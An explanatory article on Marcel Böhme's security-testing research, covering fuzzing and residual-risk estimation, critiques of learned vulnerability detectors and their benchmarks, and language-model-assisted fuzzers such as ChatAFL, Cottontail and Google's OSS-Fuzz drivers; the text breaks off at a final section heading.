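# Marcel Böhme on what language models can and cannot do for security testing

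## Before 2023: fuzzing and what a test without failures can show

Marcel Böhme is a computer scientist who leads the Software Security research group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany. His field is fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have also studied what large language models (LLMs) can add to the search for security flaws. LLMs are neural networks trained on text and code that produce text or code in answer to a prompt. By 2023 Böhme had spent almost a decade studying what automated testing finds, what resources it needs, and what a tester can conclude when it finds nothing.

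According to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025), Böhme received his doctorate from the National University of Singapore in 2014, taught at Monash University in Australia from 2018, and joined the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in 2021. Several of his tools extend AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a popular open-source fuzzer. AFLGo (2017) steers testing towards chosen places in the code, AFLSmart (2019) uses the structure of file formats, and AFLNet (2020) tests network protocols. Entropic (2020), which favours inputs that yield the most information about a program's behaviour, is the most widely used. LibFuzzer, Google's fuzzer for software libraries, uses it by default to divide testing effort among inputs. Through LibFuzzer, it runs on Google's and Microsoft's fuzzing platforms, on some 100,000 machines according to the institute. The institute also credits his group's tools with finding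 more than 100 bugs in widely used software, over 70 of them listed in the US National Vulnerability Database.

### How greybox fuzzing works

A blackbox fuzzer, the crudest kind, throws random inputs at a program without analysing its code. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the code to work out inputs that will make the program follow one path after another. This is thorough but slow. In *Program Vulnerabilities*, a Max Planck profile of Böhme, Brandstetter reports that a whitebox fuzzer manages one or two inputs per second, compared with hundreds of thousands for a blackbox fuzzer. Greybox fuzzing keeps most of the speed and adds a little feedback. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain*, class it as random testing that needs no program analysis.

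To test a library that decodes JPEG pictures, the fuzzer starts from one or more seeds, which here are small valid pictures. It picks a seed, mutates it by changing some bytes at random places, and runs the library on the result. The compiler has already inserted probes into the library that record which branches of the code each run takes. If the mutated picture reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise, it usually discards the picture. This loop often repeats more than a thousand times a second. Coverage, the amount of code that the inputs have executed, grows in small steps. When a mutation happens to get a picture past a check, further mutations of that picture can explore the code behind the check.

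The fuzzer also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's behaviour on an input is right or wrong. The usual oracle is a crash, helped by a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which makes the program crash on memory errors that might otherwise pass unnoticed. Heartbleed, a flaw that came to light in 2014, was such an error. An attacker sent a server a short string with a false, much larger length, and the server sent back the string plus whatever lay next to it in memory. Without a memory checker, a fuzzer would have treated this as an ordinary reply. For other flaws, no general checker exists. *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), a research roadmap, notes that a fuzzer can generate an input that gives an attacker unauthorised privileges without detecting the flaw.

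Fuzzing requires manual preparation. LibFuzzer tests functions inside a library, so it needs a fuzz driver (also called a harness), a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The fuzzer cannot test code that no driver reaches, however long it runs. AFL needs no special driver if a program already takes input from the command line. The input format is the other common obstacle. Many file formats open with a fixed "magic number", and a parser that does not find it rejects the file at once, so random bytes seldom reach the code beyond that check. Good seeds and a grammar that describes the format both help, but someone has to collect the seeds or write the grammar.

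### Testing as the discovery of species

When a properly set up fuzzer has run for a week without a crash, the tester has to decide whether to stop. In the roadmap, Böhme recounts meeting a company whose fuzzer was used in certifying the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk of an undiscovered flaw was tolerable, and the decision to stop rested mostly on the tester's experience.

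Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme does not dispute this, and has since argued that no tool can guarantee security. But a tester who cannot prove that bugs are absent may still be able to estimate how likely they are. Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", takes a method for this from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest finds a few species many times and many species only once, and misses an unknown number. The species seen once are the best evidence about those still missing. In *STADS*, each generated input is a specimen, and what the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code, is the species.

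The central formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. If a fuzzer has run n inputs and f1 behaviours have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f1 / n

With 20 such behaviours in 1,000,000 inputs, the chance per input is 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or one new behaviour in about 50,000 inputs. A fuzzer running 1,000 inputs a second gets through 50,000 in under a minute, so a campaign can still have new behaviours to find even when the chance per input looks tiny.

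The formula works because, if an input drawn at random from the n had come last, its behaviour would have been new only if no other input shared it, and the chance of drawing such an input is exactly f1/n. In symbols, if behaviour i has probability p_i, the expected value of f1/n is the sum over all behaviours of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), while the expected chance of something new after n inputs is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n. For large n the two are nearly equal, and the estimate is cautious because on average it is slightly too high. The tester does not need to know how many behaviours exist or how rare they are. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, checks the formula on a simulated Enigma. After 2,000 messages the estimate was 0.401, and a direct count over 1,000 further messages gave 0.412.

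Two runs that follow the same path can be counted as different behaviours if one fails and the other does not. If the campaign has found no bug, every behaviour seen so far is harmless, so any input that reveals a bug will count as a new behaviour. The residual risk, the probability that the next generated input reveals a bug after a campaign that has found none, therefore cannot exceed the probability of a new behaviour. In the example it is at most about 0.00002, and probably much less, since most new behaviours are harmless.

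Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, with AFL as the fuzzer and AddressSanitizer as the oracle. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a bound of 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number had fallen to 95 and the bound to 0.8 in a million. AFL had found no crashes by either point. AFL's own display was a poor guide by comparison. At 24 hours, it showed that the latest new path had been found 31 seconds earlier, which could encourage a tester to continue, but the estimated wait for the next one was about 15 minutes.

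One objection to any such extrapolation, made by the computer scientist John Rushby in the early 1990s, is that software does not behave continuously. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical loads because steel does, but a thousand good runs of a program need not be evidence about the next. It is easy, for example, to write a program with a branch that almost no random input will take. The roadmap answers that the estimators do not assume continuity and that typical programs do not resemble this contrived counterexample. The claim about typical programs is empirical, and it would not reassure someone who suspects a deliberately hidden backdoor.

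The bound also covers only bugs that the oracle recognises and that the fuzzer can generate inputs to trigger. If an Android app fails when the battery runs low and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, the estimate excludes that flaw. Nor does the bound cover an attacker with a better kind of tool, so Böhme describes the result as the chance that an attacker "with similar or less resources", and a fuzzer no more efficient than the assessor's, finds what the assessor missed.

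The simple formula, f1/n, also assumes that each input shows one behaviour, such as a whole path. If the tester counts blocks of code instead, one input may cover hundreds of new blocks, and f1/n becomes the expected number of new blocks, which can exceed 1. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) therefore count the inputs that contain at least one block seen only once. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of what the older count gave. The older count had erred on the safe side, because it made testers run their fuzzers for too long.

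### Fuzzers that learn as they go

Greybox fuzzing introduces a more dangerous error. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input is drawn independently from the same distribution, as in blackbox fuzzing. A greybox fuzzer is designed to change the distribution each time it keeps a new seed, so that behaviours near that seed become more likely.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the campaign above, with its 20 rare behaviours in a million inputs, produces an input that passes a difficult check. The fuzzer keeps it as a seed, mutates it 1,000 times, and finds 30 more behaviours once each. The formula now gives 50 / 1,001,000, or about 0.00005, because it still includes the million older inputs. But while the fuzzer keeps mutating that seed, the chance of finding something new is closer to 30 / 1,000, or 0.03, which is 600 times higher.

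In *STADS*, Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found the bias reasonably low. But three years later, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that estimators made for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk in a greybox campaign. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk.

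The three researchers proposed two remedies, which Lee and Böhme describe in detail. One counts rare behaviours only among inputs generated since the fuzzer last added seeds. The other makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer selects each seed. The second did better in the 2021 experiments, while the first still sometimes underestimated the risk. A bound for greybox fuzzing is therefore possible, but dividing f1 by n does not provide it.

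### What the next bug costs

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked what adding more machines would achieve when the residual risk is still too high. They ran LibFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The largest group was 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, with four runs of six hours each. To avoid setting up thousands of machines, they rescaled the clock, treating a six-hour run on one machine as a 45-minute run on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, which overstates the benefit of adding machines.

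Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, LibFuzzer needed 5 hours and 40 minutes on one machine to expose what 512 machines would expose in under a minute. But finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug, so exponential growth in machines produced at most linear growth in discoveries. On the 263 programs, a straight line fitted to discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 98% of the variation.

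This happens because the remaining bugs are increasingly rare. If one bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on, then each doubling of the inputs reveals roughly one more bug, and the tenth bug takes about 512 times as many inputs as the first. Böhme and Falk simulated this kind of distribution, a power law, and got curves like those they had measured. They call their result an empirical law because it depends on that distribution. It fails if all bugs are equally hard to find, or if only one is left.

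The measurements have limits too. The line for the OSS-Fuzz programs covers only one to eight machines. AFL's results on the XML library libxml2 did not follow a single line. They jumped unexpectedly, and a three-month run showed two separate straight stretches. With Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The exact slope for a given program is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for steeply diminishing returns looks solid. It also agrees with what Böhme told Brandstetter, that in practice software new to fuzzing yields two or three bugs a day at first and three or four a week after a few weeks, a rate that then holds steady because programmers keep introducing new bugs.

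This is partly good news for defenders. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most another five in the same time. This reassurance assumes that the attacker doesn't have a better fuzzer. Böhme and Falk conclude that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the solution is a smarter one, since even a small gain in the chance of discovery per input helps on every machine. They also print a reply from the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann, who pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer, since one that knows the grammar of its inputs can cover more code with a fraction of the computing.

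## 2023 to 2025: tests of models that label code as vulnerable

A learned vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model that labels code as vulnerable or not, usually one function at a time. Unlike fuzzing, it does not run the code. By 2023 such detectors reached up to 70% accuracy on a popular benchmark and seemed to outperform traditional program analysis. Böhme's scepticism about them goes back to two studies he co-wrote, both led by Niklas Risse, a researcher in his group.

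### Edits that should change nothing

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six detectors: UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The first five ranked between 1st and 12th on the leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a benchmark for models of code. All six are language models, but they are small by current standards. The largest, CoTexT, has 222 million parameters. The models' developers had trained them on large collections of code, and Risse and Böhme trained them further on labelled functions. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Because the models date from 2020 to 2022, their scores don't show what current models can do.

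The functions came from two datasets. The CodeXGLUE dataset, also known as Devign, holds 26,400 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, and 45.6% of them are labelled vulnerable. VulDeePecker holds 61,600 C and C++ samples, 17,700 of which contain flaws, mainly in how they handle buffers and other resources.

An edit that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged should not change whether a model labels the program as vulnerable. Risse and Böhme wrote ten such edits, plus an eleventh that picks one of the ten at random for each function. The ten edits rename the function or its parameters, reorder the parameters, add or remove comments, insert code that never runs, or move the function's body into a separate function.

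When they edited only the test functions, average accuracy on CodeXGLUE fell by 0.025 from 0.657. On VulDeePecker, the average F1 score fell by 0.043 from about 0.87. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of flaws that the detector flags). The effect varied widely between edits. Extra white space and new names lowered scores by about one percentage point or less, but pasting unrelated code into a comment lowered them by 2.1 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. A comment cannot make a program vulnerable, so adding one should not have affected the results.

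The usual remedy is to add edited code to the training data. This restored 69% of the lost accuracy on CodeXGLUE and 66% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker when the same edit was used in training and testing. When the edits differed, the scores were lower than with no remedy, 0.032 and 0.059 below the starting point. The models had learned to handle one particular edit rather than to ignore irrelevant edits in general. Training on a random mix of edits recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy lost to an edit left out of the mix.

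### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A drop of a few points would not by itself discredit a detector. The same study's other test was much more damaging. Risse and Böhme took the vulnerable functions in CodeXGLUE and retrieved the fixed version of each from its project's history. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 13,100 pairs. These edits do affect whether the code is vulnerable, so a detector should label the two versions differently.

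| Model | Accuracy on the standard test | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on pairs after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.693 | 0.414 | 0.616 |
| CoTexT | 0.673 | 0.503 | 0.607 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.655 | 0.342 | 0.596 |
| CodeBERT | 0.651 | 0.294 | 0.571 |
| VulBERTa | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.602 |
| PLBart | 0.633 | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| Average | 0.657 | 0.434 | 0.598 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on the pairs, and so would a model that always gave both versions the same label. The best of the six models scored 0.527. Training on pairs raised the average score to 0.598, but the retrained models scored only 0.559 on the standard test, so what they had learned about patches did not carry over to ordinary functions.

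Some of the labels are wrong, which limits how well any detector can score. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable. They found a flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If about a quarter of the pairs contain no flaw in either version, a perfect detector would call both versions clean and be marked wrong on one version in each of those pairs. It would still score about 0.87, so wrong labels cannot account for a score of 0.434.

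### What a function does not show without its callers

There is a deeper problem, which affects the pair test as well. This invented C function copies a name into a buffer called `dest`:

```c
void store_name(char *dest, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(dest, src, len);   /* copy len bytes */
    dest[len] = '\0';         /* mark the end of the name */
}
```

`store_name` needs room for `len` + 1 bytes. If a program always calls it with a 64-byte buffer and first checks that `len` is at most 63, the function is harmless. Another program also uses a 64-byte buffer but accepts names of any length from the network, so an attacker can send a 5,000-byte name and overwrite memory beyond the buffer. The text of `store_name` is identical in both programs, so nobody can label it correctly from that text alone. Labelling the caller instead does not help, because someone who sees only the caller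 cannot know whether `store_name` checks the length itself.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed the 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection that leading software engineering and security venues had published from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of the papers, and 95% of those from 2024, the task was to decide whether a given function, seen on its own, contains a flaw. Of the 81 papers, 53 used one or more of the same three datasets, BigVul, Devign and ReVeal.

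The team then drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets: BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently read each function with its patch and, where one existed, the public vulnerability report, which took more than 150 hours. Only 151 of the 300 functions contained the flaw (39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul). A major cause of error is that the datasets label every function changed by a security patch as vulnerable. For example, fixing a buffer overflow may add a size parameter to a function, and then every function that calls it has to change too.

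All 151 flaws depended on something outside the function. In most cases this was the behaviour of another function or the values that callers could pass in. The rest depended on type declarations, global variables or the machine running the program. If the 151 were a simple random sample, the true share of flaws visible from the function alone would be below about 2% with 95% confidence. The datasets are mostly C code, so the figure may differ for other languages.

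The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a reasonable calling program that would make each one vulnerable, succeeding for 82. This is weaker evidence, because many C functions will crash if a caller hands them a null pointer, so a harmful context is often easy to invent. The result shows that the label "secure" cannot be certain, but it doesn't show that all functions are equally suspect. An experienced reviewer would check an unchecked copy like the one in `store_name` before most other code, and a model that ranked functions by suspicion could be useful in the same way. A benchmark doesn't measure that skill if it requires a yes-or-no answer and marks it against a label that depends on code the model isn't shown.

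Missing context also makes the result on VulnPatchPairs weaker evidence against the models, because even a very good reader shown only the unpatched function would often have to guess. But such a reader should be less suspicious of the version with the added check, and the six models showed little sign of making that distinction.

### Why detectors scored well anyway

If the functions contain too little information to tell whether they are vulnerable, something else must explain the high scores. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, without the order of the words or the structure of the code. The whole process took 30 minutes on a laptop. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 on BigVul, against 0.96 for the best published detector, and 0.62 against 0.68 on Devign. It failed on DiverseVul, scoring 0.11 against 0.48.

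A model can therefore score well on two of the most popular datasets without analysing the code. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove the published detectors work that way, but its discussion calls spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation". The word counts do not support such a strong claim for DiverseVul.

BigVul's label errors provide another argument. If only 39 of every 100 functions labelled vulnerable contain the flaw, a perfect detector would flag only those 39. Its recall against the dataset's labels would be 0.39, and even with perfect precision its F1 score would be about 0.56. A detector with an F1 score of 0.96 must be reproducing many of the wrong labels. The estimate of 39 comes from a sample of 100, but sampling error is too small to explain the gap.

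A team in Berlin, with no author from Böhme's group, obtained a similar result. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) computed 23 simple measures of each function, such as the number of loops, local variables and pointer operations. They trained an ordinary classifier on these measures and compared it with seven language models on PrimeVul, a newer and cleaner dataset of about 224,500 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. Five of the models (UniXcoder, PDBERT, LineVul, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2) had extra training for the task, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o received only a prompt.

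The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.203. UniXcoder, the best of the language models, reached 0.207, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4o reached 0.053, barely above the 0.044 of random guessing. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach over 90% of the classifier's score.

Equal scores do not prove that the models relied on the 23 measures, so the team also compared earlier and later versions of the same functions to see how much of the change in a model's output they could predict from the change in those measures. They could predict 42% for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which are more than 50 times as large. Because the larger models scored no better, Weissberg and colleagues suspect that they relied on other simple features. That is reasonable, but the experiment does not establish it.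 Even for the smaller models, the evidence that changes in the measures caused the changes in output is imperfect, because a real edit changes what the code does as well as measures such as the number of loops.

These studies show that a high score on a function-level benchmark does not imply an ability to reason about code. They do not show that language models cannot find vulnerabilities, because none of the models could open another file, look up a caller or run the program. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a compiler, debugger or fuzzer and reads their output. Agents can do all three, and have since found bugs in real software. In *Why AI-based vulnerability detection isn’t as advanced as we thought…*, a 2026 article from the Berlin team's institute, BIFOLD, co-author Konrad Rieck says the results show that recent progress owes more to tools and environments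 than to the models. He may be right, but the experiments cannot show it because they gave no model any tools.

### Newer models and fuller context

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) lists carrying results from one model over to another among nine pitfalls in security research with language models. The review covered 72 papers from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and only 15.7% of the pitfalls were discussed in the paper where they occurred. Böhme is not one of the 15 authors. Two of them, joint first author Risse and Gaetano Sapia, are at the Max Planck institute, so the work involves his group but is not a statement by him. Some older detectors may never have received the faulty line in a long function, because they could read no more than 512 tokens, or word fragments. About 49% of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than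 that, and eight of the 15 detection papers in the review used at least one model with this limit.

Later paired tests gave mixed results. In *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing language models on code, GPT-4.1 labelled both versions correctly in 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs, compared with the 25% expected from independent coin flips, but Gemini 2.5 Pro called both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of them. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes a system that examines code from several perspectives. It labelled 40% of PrimeVul pairs correctly, the best result in that comparison. These results vary too much to treat the 2023 scores as the limit of what language models can do with a function and its patch. A single high score isn't conclusive either, because it may depend on how the testers phrased the question.

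A model can also label code correctly for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) checked the explanations as well as the verdicts and found faulty reasoning behind 725 of 2,394 correct answers (30.3%). In fewer than 30% of responses, the reasoning was correct for both the vulnerable and the patched version. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models trained to give labels without written reasoning still raised many false alarms on patched code.

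Risse, Liu and Böhme proposed several fixes. A detector could abstain when a function does not contain enough information, but by their count it would almost always abstain. It could also receive the whole repository as context, and researchers have since built benchmarks of this kind. *DREA* (2026) includes one with 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions, in which an agent starts from one function and may browse the rest of the project but not change it. *VulnGym* (2026) adds the cause of each flaw and the chain of code that leads to it, so testers can grade more than the verdict. Risse and colleagues had warned, however, that context alone may not fix a benchmark if a model can ignore it and still score well. The proposal they called much stronger would replace the label with a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw when the program runs, which a model cannot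 produce by counting words.

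## 2023 to 2025: roles for language models inside testing tools

When a fuzzer crashes a program, anyone can check the result by running the same input again. The weak point of fuzzing is that people must prepare seeds, input formats and fuzz drivers by hand. In 2023, while testing learned detectors with Risse, Böhme was also working with three researchers at the National University of Singapore on a fuzzer that uses a language model for some of this preparation.

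### ChatAFL

*Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing* (Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, 2024) presents ChatAFL, a fuzzer for servers that implement network protocols. These servers keep track of earlier messages, so a fuzzer has to send well-formed messages in a workable order. In the Real Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP), which clients use to control media servers, a PLAY request works only after a SETUP request. A fuzzer cannot use the RTSP specification, which is 92 pages of English prose. AFLNet, the protocol fuzzer that Böhme co-developed, instead mutates recorded exchanges, but it rarely produces kinds of message that are missing from the recordings. ChatAFL extends AFLNet by using gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model whose training data included public protocol specifications, in three ways.

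Before fuzzing starts, ChatAFL prompts the model for the grammar of every request that a client can send. The prompt contains two worked examples, so that the answer comes back in a format the fuzzer can process. A shortened grammar for PLAY looks like this:

```
PLAY <Value> RTSP/1.0
Session: <Value>
Range: <Value>
```

The fuzzer usually changes only the values that fill the `<Value>` placeholders, so it can vary a session number or a time range thousands of times without breaking the message. It also makes some blind changes, which may reach unusual cases.

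To check the grammars, two of the researchers spent eight hours extracting RTSP's ten request types from the specification by hand, then compared them with 50 answers from the model. Each type appeared in at least 42 answers. Nine of the ten grammars always matched the manual version, but PLAY lacked its optional Range field in 15 answers, even though the prompt printed in the paper includes the full PLAY grammar as an example. The model also invented two request types, each in one answer. ChatAFL therefore collects five answers and keeps what appears in most of them.

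ChatAFL then looks for request types that appear in the grammar but not in the recorded seeds. For Live555, an RTSP server, the standard seeds contain only four of the ten types. ChatAFL gives the model a recorded sequence and asks it to insert two missing types in the right places. In a trial with 100 generated requests, the model placed 99 correctly, but Live555 accepted only 55% at first. About 20% used functions that Live555 does not support. The other rejected requests had wrong session numbers, because the server assigns these during the exchange and the prompt had not included them. With the right numbers, the server accepted those requests too.

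From then on, the fuzzer runs without the model until 512 consecutive message sequences reach nothing new. ChatAFL then sends the model the exchange so far and prompts it for a request that would move the server into another state. In a trial with 100 prompts for each of four server states, 69% to 89% of the suggestions were requests of a type that changes the state.

Most of the model's mistakes do little harm in this design. If it makes up a request, the server usually rejects it and the fuzzer moves on. AddressSanitizer, rather than the model, detects bugs while the server runs. By contrast, when a learned detector gives a wrong label, that label is the final result. Omissions are more serious, because the fuzzer may never try a request type that is missing from both the grammar and the seeds.

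The researchers compared ChatAFL with AFLNet and with NSFuzz, which extends AFLNet by tracking the variables that store a server's state. They ran each fuzzer ten times on each of six servers, for 24 hours per run. The researchers found the new bugs in separate 24-hour runs on the servers' latest versions.

| Server | State transitions, gain over AFLNet | Code branches, gain over AFLNet | New bugs found by ChatAFL |
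|---|---|---|---|
| Live555 | 91.0% | 2.4% | 7 |
| ProFTPD | 42.9% | 8.0% | 1 |
| PureFTPD | 29.9% | 7.4% | 0 |
| Kamailio | 30.1% | 7.0% | 1 |
| Exim | 73.0% | 3.9% | 0 |
| forked-daapd | 18.7% | 6.2% | 0 |
| Average or total | 47.6% | 5.8% | 9 |

ChatAFL covered on average 42.7% more transitions and 6.7% more branches than NSFuzz. The transition figures are rough, because the researchers had no official map of each server's states and counted every distinct response code as a state. The gain in code coverage is modest, though ChatAFL needed on average only a sixth of the time to match AFLNet's 24-hour coverage. Grammars alone raised average code coverage by 3.0%. Adding the extra seeds brought the gain to 3.9%, and adding the messages for stalled runs brought it to 5.8%. The grammars barely helped on Live555 and Kamailio, which accept requests with missing or wrong header fields.

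In the same time, AFLNet found three of the nine bugs and NSFuzz found four. Neither found any bugs beyond these nine. By the time the researchers submitted the paper, developers had confirmed seven of the nine and fixed three. Live555 had the most new bugs and the smallest gain in code coverage, which suggests that the order of messages mattered more there than reaching new lines. One Live555 bug requires the sequence SETUP, PLAY, PAUSE, PLAY. The recorded seeds contained no PAUSE request, and neither AFLNet nor NSFuzz generated one in any run. ChatAFL started with one because the language model had added it to the seeds.

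An engineer who had read the specification could have added it too. The experiment did not include AFLNet with seeds and grammars written by an expert, so it shows that a model can take over this work, but not that the model does it better. Seven of the nine bugs were in one server, so the experiment is also weak evidence of how many bugs to expect elsewhere. Meng and colleagues limit ChatAFL to text-based protocols with public specifications and warn that it may do worse on proprietary ones. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) extends the idea by using a language model to build and adjust the whole protocol model from which a fuzzer works.

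### Cottontail

Böhme and five co-authors also developed Cottontail, a tool that uses a language model in concolic execution, a slower and more systematic kind of testing. Concolic execution is a form of whitebox fuzzing that runs a program on an ordinary input and records the conditions that decided which branches it took. It then reverses one condition and passes the resulting set to a constraint solver, a program that computes values satisfying logical conditions. Those values form a new input that should take the other branch.

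This works badly on parsers. *COTTONTAIL* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a JavaScript program containing the word `return`, where the reversed condition requires the second character's code to be at least that of the digit 9. Z3, a standard solver, produces `r9turn`, which satisfies the condition but isn't valid JavaScript, so the parser rejects it and the code behind the parser stays untested. Cottontail's language model chooses `e` and then completes the rest of the program. It can also make the input longer, whereas existing concolic tools keep the seed's length.

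The share of generated inputs that got past the parser rose from 2.1% with Z3 to 46.0% with the model for libxml2, from 14.7% to 62.7% for the database SQLite, from 0.1% to 22.7% for the JavaScript interpreter MuJS, and from 12.5% to 43.8% for the library JSON-C. The improvement was more than a hundredfold only for MuJS and between 3.5-fold and 22-fold for the other three programs, although Tu and colleagues describe it as more than a hundredfold. A solver's answer satisfies the condition by construction, but a model's answer may not, so Cottontail includes a validator that refines unsound answers.

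The model also writes seeds before testing starts and again when coverage stops growing, much as it does in ChatAFL. On eight libraries for XML, SQL, JavaScript and JSON, Cottontail covered on average 30.73% more lines and 41.32% more branches than existing concolic tools. Tu and colleagues also found six previously unknown memory flaws. All six have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, and developers have fixed four.

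### The 2030 roadmap

*Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024) is a research agenda that sets out the joint positions of six academics in 31 numbered challenges and opportunities. They are most hopeful about using language models to set up security tools, and cite ChatAFL as a "promising precedent" for this. Under item O6, they point out that setting up a fuzzer, or fitting a static analyser (which examines code without running it) into the build process, requires someone who knows both the tool and the software. They imagine that even a layperson will be able to do this in future.

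They are more cautious about detection (item O5). A conventional static analyser needs people to encode the rules of each programming language, while a learned detector needs only training data and could in principle handle any language. But the six are unsure whether anyone can curate enough good data. Because language models make up facts, the six want researchers to establish where these methods work and where they don't. They also expect new combinations of learned and symbolic methods, a description that fits Cottontail. A separate item on evaluation cites Risse and Böhme's finding that detectors could not tell vulnerable functions from patched ones.

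In item O3, the six judged in 2024 that programming assistants tended to produce faulty and potentially insecure code, and they feared that busy programmers would accept it without much thought. They left open whether generated code could one day be more secure than code written by people.

The six do not list triage or repair as separate tasks for a language model. They expect machines alone to write or review some patches, and conclude that if software changes faster, a fuzzing run on a new change should take minutes, not the customary 24 hours. They also note, without proposing a language model for triage, that users of a third-party component with a known flaw still have to work out whether the flaw affects their own program, and that few tools can produce a run of the program to confirm it. Existing ways of removing such flaws may break the software that depends on the component.

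### Google's fuzz drivers and the cost of a prompt

Google was already using models for setup and triage. In *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (November 2024), its OSS-Fuzz team reported 26 new vulnerabilities that it had found with fuzz drivers written or improved by a language model. The projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the internet's traffic. It had probably been there for two decades, and the team said the existing drivers could not have exposed it.

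The model drafts a driver from the source code of the function to test and examples of how other code calls it. If the driver does not compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. A short trial run then identifies drivers that crash immediately because of their own mistakes, and the model corrects those too. By November 2024 this process had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January, and had added more than 370,000 lines of covered code. In cJSON, a small library for JSON data, a generated driver exposed a flaw in a function that already had a driver written by a person. An existing driver can miss such a flaw even in lines it covers, because running a line once does not test every state in which it can run.

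Drivers can also cause false alarms. If a driver calls `store_name` from the previous section with a length that the real program would never allow, the resulting crash is not evidence of a flaw in the real program. Google therefore also prompts the model to assess whether a crash comes from the driver or from the project. In one case the model correctly attributed a crash to a driver that had freed memory too early. The team still required human review before reporting a flaw, and expected to find more real flaws among the unreviewed crashes. It had no results to share on automatic patches. Böhme's group later built an agent to check whether a crash in a single function is reachable from the whole program.

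Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University similarly distinguished good uses from bad ones in *Is "AI" useful for fuzzing?* (2024), a keynote he gave in Vienna two months before Google's announcement. In the abstract, he wrote that using models to write drivers had demonstrable benefits, and that using them to produce seeds, or to evolve programs that generate seeds, was promising. Using a model to generate inputs inside the fuzzing loop seemed to him "obviously misguided".

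Speed is a good reason to keep the model out of the fuzzing loop. If a model takes one second to answer, a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second could have tried 1,000 mutations in that time. ChatAFL mostly keeps the model out, using it before fuzzing and then only when the fuzzer is stuck. Cottontail uses its model inside the loop to solve constraints, but whitebox fuzzing is slower than greybox fuzzing anyway, so a slow answer matters less there and a valid input is worth more. In *ELFUZZ*, Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025) pursued the direction that the keynote had called promising. Their model writes and evolves whole input generators for a given program, which can then run without the model.

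### Why Böhme expects no guarantees

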